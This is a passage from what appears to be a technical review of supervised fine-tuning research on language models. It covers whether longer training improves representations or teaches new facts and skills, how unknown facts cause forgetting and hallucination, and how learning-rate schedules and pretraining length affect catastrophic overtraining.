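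Li and colleagues also altered representations, but in pretrained models. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on SciQ, which consists of four-option science questions, fell from 97.0 to 15.5 percent. Removing the highest-variance directions had little effect, so directions with little variance evidently carry information the model needs. The experiment shows that drastic narrowing can destroy an ability, but not that moderate expansion during SFT creates or improves one. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

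Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in the base model with the same blocks from the fine-tuned model, and also did the reverse. In one comparison on OLMo2-13B, exchanging the first or last fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and exchanging middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to determine which layers hold the benefits of SFT.

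Their second experiment had larger effects. They divided each model into five blocks of layers and added LoRA weights only to chosen blocks, keeping the number of trainable weights about the same. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | All layers (%) | Best choice of blocks (%) | Blocks trained, counting from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28 | 37.5 | Second |
| OLMo2-13B | 27 | 30 | Second to fourth |
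| OLMo2-32B | 29 | 32 | Second and third |

Training only the first or last block generally did worse. On OLMo2-1B, for instance, training the last block gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for all layers. Which layers are trained therefore affects the result, which fits the correlation that Harada and colleagues found for middle layers.

The advantage of the best blocks is probably overstated, because Zhao and colleagues compared several choices and the winner differed between models. A gain of 3 points could partly be luck, although a gain of 9.5 points is harder to explain that way. The experiment shows that it matters which blocks developers train, but not that any measured change in the representations, such as a lower CKA or a higher intrinsic dimension, caused the better answers.

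Liu and colleagues tried to reverse the collapse by giving the model a short period of general instruction training after the refusal stage. Effective rank rose from 0.58 to 0.64, and the score on the new task rose from 60.7 to 65.2. But general instruction data could help the model learn a new task whether or not it changes effective rank. They also ran a more specific test, penalizing similar activations during training, but they report the results only in graphs. Without a control that improves learning equally while leaving effective rank low, it is unclear whether the rise in effective rank caused the improvement.

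### Has anyone shown that longer training gives better representations?

None of the six studies shows that longer fine-tuning produces better representations. The number of directions a representation uses isn't enough to judge whether it is better than another. A reasonable standard is how easily a model can learn an unfamiliar task from it. Only Liu and colleagues measured anything close to that, and the scores got worse with further training. Janapati and Ji followed repeated epochs more closely, but found no reliable relationship between intrinsic dimension and accuracy, even on the task being trained.

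Better answers after longer training also don't show how much a model's internal representations have changed. A model can score higher just by learning to finish its answers, as in the MMLU-Pro recovery, with little change in how it represents law or biology. The next section covers the separate question of whether longer training teaches new abilities.

A more direct experiment would be to save a model after one epoch and after eight, freeze both copies, and train the same simple classifier on their activations for an unrelated task. The classifier's results wouldn't depend on how long the model's answers were or whether the model finished them. If the classifier learned faster from the eight-epoch copy, that would be evidence of better representations. A third copy, trained on new examples for as many updates as the eight-epoch copy, would show whether repetition was responsible.

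## Does longer fine-tuning teach anything new?

On the elicitation view of SFT, the base model already has the abilities that appear after fine-tuning, and training only makes it use them more reliably. On the acquisition view, training adds abilities the base model lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws this distinction between training that makes behaviours the model could already produce more likely and training that enlarges the set of behaviours it can produce.

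Zhou and colleagues took the elicitation view when they trained LIMA on 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style or format for interacting with users. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) supports this view with a method that fine-tunes models without human labels. The method matched or exceeded training on human labels across a range of tasks, which suggests that the labels added little the models didn't already have.

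### What each view predicts

If fine-tuning only brings out abilities the model already has, gains should come early and then level off. A few hundred examples should work nearly as well as many thousands, and an ability that seems lost should return after brief retraining. If fine-tuning teaches new abilities, gains should continue as the dataset grows, as long as the added examples contain something the model hasn't learned.

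Whether an ability is new can be a matter of degree. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem about once in a million attempts. Strictly speaking, it already has the ability, but if fine-tuning raises the success rate to one in two, users would say it had learned something. It is easier to judge whether a fact is new, because a model can't work out an arbitrary name by reasoning.

### A thin wrapper over old abilities

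In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested these views on tasks so simple that they knew exactly what each model could do. They pretrained a small model on strings of letters, teaching it to count a's, b's or c's, among other things. They then fine-tuned it only to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a's, so the model could find the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

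The model relied on this shortcut when only 0.1 percent of the counting examples in pretraining had involved counting b's. A model using the shortcut answers five when given four a's and nine b's. The fine-tuned model's accuracy at counting a's also collapsed, as if fine-tuning had replaced the old ability.

Three tests suggested that the old ability was still there:

- **Pruning.** Removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the model good at counting a's again and worse at its new task.
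- **Probing.** A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could still read the number of a's from the middle of the network.
- **Reverse fine-tuning.** When the researchers trained the model to count a's again, it recovered faster than a control model that had learned to count b's in pretraining instead.

Jain and colleagues call the small added computation a wrapper. Here the wrapper adds one to an intact count of a's.

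The wrapper was thinnest at the lower of two learning rates, a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining. At the higher rate, a tenth of the pretraining average, the probe became less accurate at reading the number of a's if b's had been rare in pretraining. The higher rate also allowed the model to learn to count b's properly when the shortcut failed in some of the training examples. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model an ability it had barely practised before, although Jain and colleagues emphasize that fine-tuning rarely changes underlying abilities.

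The effect of training length is less clear, because the reverse fine-tuning tests were run only after 10,000 updates. The old ability had survived that fairly long run, but recovering it wasn't always quick. It took 100 to 1,000 updates if b's had been common in pretraining and about 3,000 if they had been rare, compared with 4,500 for the control model.

Jain and colleagues also define an ability in a way that makes them more likely to find that it survives fine-tuning. They count it as present if a linear readout from any layer gives the right answer, even if the model never outputs that answer.

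The researchers repeated the reverse fine-tuning test on models that write simple English stories, first training them to stop using plot twists. At the higher learning rate, two of the three training methods left twists in 31 and 44 percent of stories, so there was less lost ability for retraining to restore. The third method reduced the share to 12 percent, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 updates of retraining to write twists, the share was 56 percent in this fine-tuned model and 31 percent in the control. After 300 updates, it was 69 percent in the fine-tuned model and 44 percent in the control.

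These models are tiny by current standards, but the MMLU-Pro score of a larger model, Qwen3-14B, recovered similarly quickly during training on mathematics alone.

### The model learns unknown facts late

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when fine-tuning examples contain facts that are new to the base model. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions about people, places and works. To test which facts the model could already produce, they collected 170 of its answers to each question, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct.

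When half the training facts were known and half unknown, the model learned the unknown ones more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it gave the right answer to every training question, but its accuracy on other questions had fallen from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

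Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results from every epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

For a dataset in which half the facts are known to the model and half are unknown, the formula predicts that learning all the known facts adds 3.65 points of accuracy, and that then learning all the unknown ones subtracts 4.15. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy, but it describes a correlation.

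They also trained separate models, each on a single kind of fact. Each cell below shows accuracy at the best early checkpoint, then after 50 epochs.

| Base model's top answer on the training facts | All test questions (%) | Test facts it had always answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Sometimes correct | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Never correct, but some random samples were | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
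| Never correct, nor was any sample | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to more than 40% of the questions it had always answered correctly before. Fifty epochs on well-known facts did almost no damage, so repetition alone can't explain the loss. Removing the unknown facts from mixed datasets made almost no difference at the best checkpoint, which came early in training, but helped considerably at 50 epochs.

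The results are also evidence against the strongest form of the elicitation view, which holds that fine-tuning teaches only format. All four models were trained on the same format, but their accuracy at their best checkpoints ranged from 37.5 to 43.6 percent. Fine-tuning on half-known facts improved the model's recall of other half-known facts.

### More facts can hurt within one pass

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, varied the number of facts instead of epochs. They trained five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for one epoch on questions about places. They sorted the training facts into five groups by how often the base model completed them correctly, then trained on sets of 60 to 1,920 examples and on whole groups of many thousands.

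Accuracy rose up to 240 examples and then usually fell. Each update used eight examples, so 240 examples took only 30 updates and 1,920 took 240. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on test questions about the same topics. The last three columns come from an experiment described below, in which the researchers restored some of the weights to their pre-fine-tuning values.

| Base model correct on training facts (%) | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920, 20% of weights reset | 1,920, 40% reset | 1,920, 60% reset |
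|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 1.5 |
| Up to 25 | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| 25 to 50 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 to 75 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Over 75 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 0.6 |

Adding examples did the most harm when they contained facts the model didn't already know. When they contained the facts it knew best, accuracy rose slightly in these runs. That doesn't fit Ye and colleagues' claim that 240 examples are best for every kind of data.

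Their headline figure, a drop of up to 14 points, also overstates the effect of dataset size. It compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones, so the two sets differ in familiarity as well as size. For unknown facts alone, they report a drop of 8.9 points, somewhat smaller than the one in the table.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gekhman and colleagues, who found that unknown facts did little harm to their model until it had learned them over many epochs. Here the damage came within one pass. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it fine-tuned models on facts about new individuals. Accuracy on old facts fell quickly, while the new facts took many more updates to learn, so the damage can apparently come before the learning. Different models and learning rates may also explain part of the conflict.

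### What happens when researchers undo the updates?

Ye and colleagues first checked how far fine-tuning had moved the model's predictions. They used questions that the base model answered reliably and looked at the first token of the answer. For each question they took the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model rated highest, rescaled both models' probabilities to add up to 1 over those ten, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

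KL = Σ p_i log(p_i ÷ p′_i)

where p_i is the fine-tuned model's probability for token i and p′_i is the base model's. The result is zero if the two models agree. The rescaling reduces the influence of words such as "the", which the base model often puts before an answer.

Divergence from the base model's predictions fell as the number of examples increased from 60 to 240, then rose, most steeply for the least-known facts. Accuracy fell as the divergence rose, but this doesn't show that the divergence caused the drop in accuracy.

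To test the cause more directly, the researchers reset the weights that had changed most to their original values. The 1 percent of weights that changed most accounted for about 70 percent of the total change, and the top 20 percent for about 92 percent. Resetting that 20 percent improved all five models trained on 1,920 examples. For the model trained on unknown facts, it recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by training on 1,920 examples instead of 240.

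Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90 percent of the updates are unnecessary, measured by the total size of the changes rather than the number of weights. How much can be undone varies by model. Resetting 40 percent of the weights caused two of the five models to collapse, and resetting 60 percent caused all of them to. After fine-tuning on only 240 examples of the best-known facts, even resetting 20 percent lowered accuracy from 54.0 to 46.5 percent. A developer would have to find the right share to reset by testing.

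This experiment resembles the pruning test for wrappers, but it is weaker evidence that old knowledge survives fine-tuning. Pruning only removes weights, so any ability that reappears must have been in the remaining weights. But resetting weights to their base-model values could restore facts that fine-tuning had erased.

### Why do old facts suffer?

Gekhman and colleagues suspect that unknown facts teach a model to give answers it has no basis for. When they replaced the answers to unknown training facts with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model did answer stayed at 61.8 percent from the best early checkpoint to the fiftieth epoch. But this change also removed the new facts themselves, so the result can't show whether the guessing or the facts had caused the damage.

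Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They first reproduced the earlier result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 percent within one or two epochs, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop. The replication isn't fully independent, because the two studies share an author, but it extends the result to other model families.

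They then trained the model on invented facts about places. When the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the model began to make mistakes about real cities, and the damage grew with the number of facts. When the names were random codes, there was almost no damage, even with a million new facts. If the model were simply running out of storage space, there should have been damage in both cases.

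The results also fit the guessing explanation less well, since training on either kind of name teaches the model to answer without prior knowledge. But they don't rule it out, because a model could learn to guess only when it sees a random code, just as models in earlier sections tied a habit to a cue in the prompt.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a model that learns new facts becomes more likely to give them as answers even in unrelated contexts. Ren and Sutherland similarly found that training a model on the response to one prompt made that response more probable for other training prompts.

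### Can a model learn new facts without losing old ones?

Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to reduce the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training on all the facts with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. The model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, which had taught it 95 percent of them. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model new facts with little loss of old ones.

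They also trained only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model learned the task but only 1 percent of the new facts, and its accuracy on other known facts stayed at 93 percent. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the model learned the new facts and lost about as many old ones as in ordinary fine-tuning.

The damage is smaller with ordinary instruction data. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, lowered its accuracy on a set of held-out facts from 82.0 to 79.5 percent. With self-distillation, accuracy rose to 85.2 percent instead.

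Another approach is to remove facts the base model can't recall from the training responses. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this for Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 conversations. They split each response into separate claims, tested which ones the base model could recall, and had another model rewrite the response without the rest.

They then asked for biographies of 500 people. The share of correct claims rose from 36 percent with ordinary SFT to 56 percent with the rewritten data, but refusals rose from 4 to 252. Correct claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while false ones fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. The model avoided many errors by saying less, which helps only users who prefer no answer to a wrong one.

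Fine-tuning can add new facts, as the acquisition view holds. Short runs mostly improve recall of what the model already knows. Repeated passes can make it memorize new answers, though it usually forgets some old ones in the process. It is less certain how useful the new answers are, because Kaplan and colleagues measured learning on the training questions, so a model could pass without being able to use the fact in a different question.

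### Formats need little training

Models learn short answer formats much faster than facts. Llama-3-8B reached its best accuracy on most kinds of facts after only 30 updates, and Kaplan and colleagues' model learned to answer questions in the expected form within one or two epochs.

Fine-tuning here mostly elicits what the model could already do. PaLM 2-S could already give short answers when Gekhman and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning made that behaviour the default. When Ye and colleagues reset most of the weights that fine-tuning had changed, scores suddenly collapsed, perhaps because the model lost that default. A base model that has stored a town's location would still score close to zero if it continued the question instead of answering it. But the mixture of old and new weights might also have failed to work as a network, and scores on mathematics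 problems and summaries fell to zero too.

Long reasoning is a harder format to learn, and Qwen3-14B needed several epochs before it reliably ended its answers. The evidence gives little reason to train on short formats for more than an epoch or two. Much of the benefit of training longer on long formats may still come from learning the format.

### Does fine-tuning create reasoning skills?

Yu and colleagues divide studies of this question into those that find models mainly learn to imitate and those that find models become more capable.

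Yang and colleagues (2025) substantially improved a model's reasoning scores with just ten examples whose content they had corrupted. This is striking evidence for imitation, because the model can't have learned correct mathematics from those examples and must have gained something from their form. Kopiczko and colleagues' gains from solutions with wrong final answers are weaker evidence for imitation. But neither result shows that good examples teach nothing more. That would require corrupted examples to work as well as correct ones even in long runs on large datasets.

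Yu and colleagues also cite work in which models trained only on the shortest correct solutions did not learn to backtrack, while reinforcement learning taught them to. Those solutions contained no backtracking, so the result is weak evidence that SFT can't teach the skill.

By contrast, *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025), by Matsutani and colleagues, found that fine-tuning added correct solution paths on mathematics problems but kept the incorrect ones, while reinforcement learning removed incorrect ones. A fine-tuned model can therefore solve more problems when given many attempts at each, without becoming more accurate on a single attempt.

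This seems to contradict the earlier finding that extra epochs reduce the share of problems a model solves when given many attempts. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning first adds solution paths from the training examples and repetition later concentrates probability on a few of them, as may have happened to Kopiczko and colleagues' Qwen3-8B after 16 epochs.

A skill should count as new only if it lets the fine-tuned model solve problems that the base model can't solve even with many more attempts, a generous token limit and worked examples in its prompt. Solving more problems in a fixed number of attempts doesn't prove that the model has learned a new skill, because the base model may only have left its answers unfinished or needed more attempts.

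Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that doesn't rely on counting attempts. In a study by Yao and colleagues (2026), models trained on worked reasoning combined simple skills to solve unseen and more complex problems. Combining skills goes beyond imitating a format, but it still requires the simpler skills, which may be why the weakest models gained so little from long solutions.

For reasoning, the evidence favours a mixture of the two views. Fine-tuning on a few hundred long solutions can bring out much of a strong base model's existing ability, and repeating them makes that ability more reliable. Any new skill is more likely to come from examples of methods the model rarely or never uses, such as the rare ones in Hou and colleagues' larger datasets. Extra epochs can help a model learn those methods only if the data contain them.

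## Why do learning rate and pretraining length change the damage?

Two fine-tuning runs can reach the same SFT loss but cause different amounts of forgetting, because many different settings of a model's billions of weights fit a few thousand examples equally well. How much earlier ability the model loses depends on how far its weights moved and in which directions. The fine-tuning learning rate affects that movement, and pretraining length affects how much harm a given movement does.

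### Distance and curvature

Let θ be the base model's weights, Δθ the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L the loss on text like the pretraining data, which stands in for the model's old abilities. For small changes,

L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

H is the Hessian, a square matrix with one row and one column for every weight. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to weights i and j, which is how quickly the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. The full expansion also includes a term with the slope of L at θ, but long pretraining brings that slope close to zero, so researchers usually leave the term out.

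Take a model with only two weights, where H has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a and b, the old loss rises by ½(10a² + 0.1b²). Suppose the new task depends only on the sum of the two weights, and that sum has to rise by 0.3. Each of these changes solves the new task perfectly:

| Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Distance moved | Rise in old loss |
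|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.4500 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.1136 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0045 |

Moving only the first weight does 100 times as much damage as moving only the second by the same distance. Splitting the change between them is the shortest solution, but it does 25 times as much damage as moving only the second. Doubling the distance along any one direction quadruples the damage.

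Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared the approximation with the actual rise in loss after fine-tuning 60-million-parameter models on code. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates but increasingly overestimated the damage as the rate grew. For large changes, it works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction.

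In an older experiment, the training settings for both the old and new tasks affected how much networks forgot, but those for the old task mattered more. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) taught small networks to recognize handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, then trained them on a different shuffle. The networks' forgetting score was 1.6 with settings that favour low curvature for both tasks, 4.8 with those settings for only the first task, 12.5 with them for only the second, and 19.4 with them for neither.

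Mirzadeh and colleagues call a high learning rate "a double-edged sword". While a network learns its first task, a high rate tends to steer it towards regions of low curvature. On a later task, a high rate moves the weights further from the values that suited the first task.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued, but the fine-tuned versions didn't. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations used to train models to be helpful and harmless, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did up to 3 percent worse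 on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges responses to instructions. Its scores were about as low as those of the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

They call this catastrophic overtraining, although the drops are modest. They averaged three fine-tuning runs and tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the drops. Li and colleagues also found that pretraining OLMo2-1B for longer led to higher loss on unfamiliar instructions after SFT.

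The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger one may not have been pretrained long enough to show it. The effect also depended on the type of fine-tuning. When Springer and colleagues taught OLMo-1B to process images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on the image tasks, while some of its scores on other tasks fell.

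The OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so later checkpoints had seen more tokens but had also trained at a lower rate. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning rate schedule that ended at zero. They then disturbed the weights and measured perplexity on web text.

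In the first experiment, the same amount of random noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, a pattern the paper calls progressive sensitivity. Early in pretraining, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so the noisy version also got better. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and the noisy version got worse. With more noise, this turning point came after fewer pretraining tokens.

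Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best rate for each new task helped only sometimes. Across six datasets, very long pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of them and on the new task for two. Neither problem appeared with a set of questions about social situations. A lower fine-tuning rate can compensate for a more sensitive model, but the model may then learn the new task less well.

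### Why longer pretraining could make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues also proved that overtraining can occur in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network multiplies its input by two matrices in turn, and pretraining adjusts the matrices so that their product matches a target matrix. The target has d independent features, whose strengths are its singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. Starting from tiny weights, the network learns these features one at a time, strongest first, so it learns more of them when pretraining is longer.

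Suppose random noise with variance γ² then disturbs every weight. Having learned feature n changes the expected loss of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n) × σ_n

Learning the feature removes an error of σ_n², but noise in that feature then adds an error of 2dγ²σ_n. This happens because the network stores each feature as a product of weights in the two matrices. Noise in one matrix hardly affects the product while the weights in both are near zero, but once the weights have grown, each matrix amplifies the noise in the other.

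If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 can lower the noisy loss by up to 3, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. The network learns weak features last, so beyond some point each additional feature raises the noisy loss.

A second theorem considers fine-tuning instead of noise. The new task has the same features but different strengths, and fine-tuning can change only the features that the network has already learned. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the old task and 3 in the new one. If pretraining had not yet learned the feature, its strength in the network stays at 0, and it adds (0 − 1)² = 1 to the error on the old task. If pretraining had learned it, fine-tuning moves its strength to 3, and it adds (3 − 1)² = 4.

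Overtraining is inevitable in this network if nothing restrains fine-tuning and the features learned late are much stronger in the new task than in the old one. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights postpones the damage but also makes the network fit the new task less closely.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the network is linear, its inputs are Gaussian, and the two tasks share exactly the same features. Pretraining also proceeds in infinitely small steps, so there is no learning-rate schedule. The results show that longer training alone can increase sensitivity, but not whether it is the main cause of the increase in language models.

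### Comparing runs with the same SFT loss

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) first studied the effect of the fine-tuning learning rate. They trained four models of about a billion parameters each (OLMo, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates until the models overfit. They held the rate constant after a warm-up so that decay wouldn't confound the comparison. They compared checkpoints with the same SFT training loss, regardless of how many updates each had needed to reach it.

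At the same loss, models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. This may be because their weights moved further. Rofin and colleagues argue that distance can't easily explain the difference, because all the models had made the same progress on the SFT task. But equal loss doesn't imply equal distance in the weights, as the two-weight example shows.

They also measured how much the activations had changed. For one layer, they found the directions in which each model's activations varied most, then averaged the principal angles between the base model's set and the fine-tuned model's set. An average of zero means that the two models use the same directions. At equal SFT loss, the average angle was larger after training at a higher learning rate, and most of the difference between rates appeared early in the run.

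To find out why, they examined the first 100 updates, measuring the loss and the angle of the activations partway through each step. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the size of the step, but each further increase in step size lowered the loss by a smaller amount. With invented numbers, a small step might lower the loss by 0.10 and turn the activations by 0.01 radians, while a step twice as large would turn them by 0.02 radians but lower the loss by only 0.15. Lowering the loss by 0.30 would then take three small steps, which turn the activations by 0.03 radians in total, or two large steps, which turn them by 0.04, so the run with more updates would change the model less.

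*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, by Jiacheng Lin and others, also found that lower learning rates can reduce the loss of general ability while the model learns the new task about equally well, according to *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026). *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* also lists studies that report forgetting from a single fixed training recipe, or that choose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. These studies may overstate how much forgetting SFT has to cause.

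A low learning rate isn't always better for a fixed number of epochs. Ren and colleagues found that a low rate kept Qwen3-14B in its early dip for two epochs. That model had made less progress in learning the long reasoning style of its training data, whereas Rofin and colleagues compared models that had made equal progress. Training on Rofin and colleagues' conversations also lowered general scores in every run, while Ren and colleagues' long mathematics solutions eventually raised many of them. The curvature formula describes what a model loses on old text but doesn't account for any useful habits it learns from the new data.

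### How the pretraining schedule enters

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of H, the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. The learning rate limits how sharp a region training can settle in. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from a minimum along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the weights move out of the region. With a rate of 0.1, training therefore can't settle in regions with a sharpness above 20, while a rate of 0.01 raises that limit to 200.

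Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining could thus let a model settle where later changes do more damage. But the exact limit of 2/η applies to gradient descent on a whole dataset, and language models train on small batches with optimizers that rescale each step. Rofin and colleagues therefore measured sharpness in five real models. Finding the Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much computation, so they added random noise to the weights and measured how far the predictions changed.

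This is nearly the same test that Springer and colleagues had used for sensitivity, but the new results also show when sharpness rises. Two of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, and the rate then decayed. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase, even as they processed more tokens, and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

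Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining for the same number of updates. At high fine-tuning learning rates (LRs), later checkpoints forgot more, which supports the original finding about overtraining. But SmolLM3's forgetting jumped when its pretraining learning rate began to decay, as did the change in its activations. They conclude that overtraining comes from "LR decay rather than token budget alone".

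They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Developers often also change the data mixture near the end of pretraining, which could affect how easily a model forgets. Showing that decay is responsible requires pretraining models with different schedules, which two other groups have done.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with several learning rate schedules, then tried many fine-tuning learning rates on each. Before SFT, the models pretrained without decay had a validation loss 0.071 and 0.127 higher than the best models with decay. After SFT, they averaged 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness. A lead of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but the models without decay led at both sizes, and led again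 by 0.8 and 1.1 points in a second experiment that added a stage of training before SFT.

Watts and colleagues varied the length of the learning rate decay in 60-million-parameter models. Decay over the last 20 percent of pretraining produced the best base model, but decay over the last 5 percent, the shortest period they tried, produced the least forgetting when they matched models on fine-tuning loss. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse.

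Watts and colleagues also tested curvature more directly by pretraining with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each update, SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. It therefore favours regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. After fine-tuning on code, the old loss of a model pretrained with SAM rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a normally pretrained model with the same fine-tuning loss. SAM lowered the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights, and they attribute the smaller rise to this lower curvature rather than to the weights moving less.

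The benefit partly carried over to OLMo-2-1B. Using SAM for 50 billion tokens late in training reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 35 percent after fine-tuning on general instructions. The paper is inconsistent about the music dataset. Its results section reports more robustness on all four datasets, but its conclusion reports no improvement in forgetting on music.

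Together these experiments make it likely that the drop in learning rate at the end of pretraining causes part of the fragility, but the number of tokens may matter too. In the controlled experiments of Springer and colleagues, every model's rate fell to zero, yet sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. Decay could also explain some of that growth, because a longer schedule includes more updates at low rates. A cleaner test would be to pretrain models at the same constant rate for different lengths of time and then fine-tune them all. The constant-rate phases of SmolLM3 and Apertus are the closest evidence so far, and they suggest that extra tokens add little sharpness until the rate falls.

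### Eight epochs can mean different amounts of fine-tuning

The learning rate schedule also matters during fine-tuning. In the earlier eight-epoch comparison by O'Neill and colleagues, the run with a constant learning rate kept much less of its ability to follow instructions than the run with decay (0.15 against 0.39 on IFEval). It also did worse on the customer-support task in its training data.

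A learning rate that follows a cosine curve down to nearly zero averages about half its peak. If the size of each update is proportional to the learning rate, the updates in the constant-rate run's eight epochs added up to about the same total size as sixteen epochs on the decayed schedule would have. This is one run on one task, so it is only indicative.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also affects the damage. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the step for each weight separately, based on that weight's recent gradients. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in all its directions. O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for one epoch on each of their four customer tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each optimizer by validation loss. Judged task quality was about the same with both optimizers, but the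 models trained with Muon had higher IFEval accuracy on all four tasks, by an average of 0.09.

Muon also ended in regions that were flatter by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8. This is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss at the end of the run, whereas H is the curvature of the old loss at the start, so the result doesn't show whether Muon moved the weights less far or in less harmful directions. The result is also tentative because it rests on one checkpoint per optimizer for each task.

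Even on the same dataset, how much fine-tuning a model has had depends on the learning rate as well as the number of epochs. One epoch of 100 updates at a constant rate of 10⁻⁴ has a total step size of 0.01, while three such epochs at 10⁻⁵ have a total of 0.003. In the sixteen-epoch tests by Ren and colleagues, training at a high constant rate led to a broad decline, but some other runs of the same length did not.

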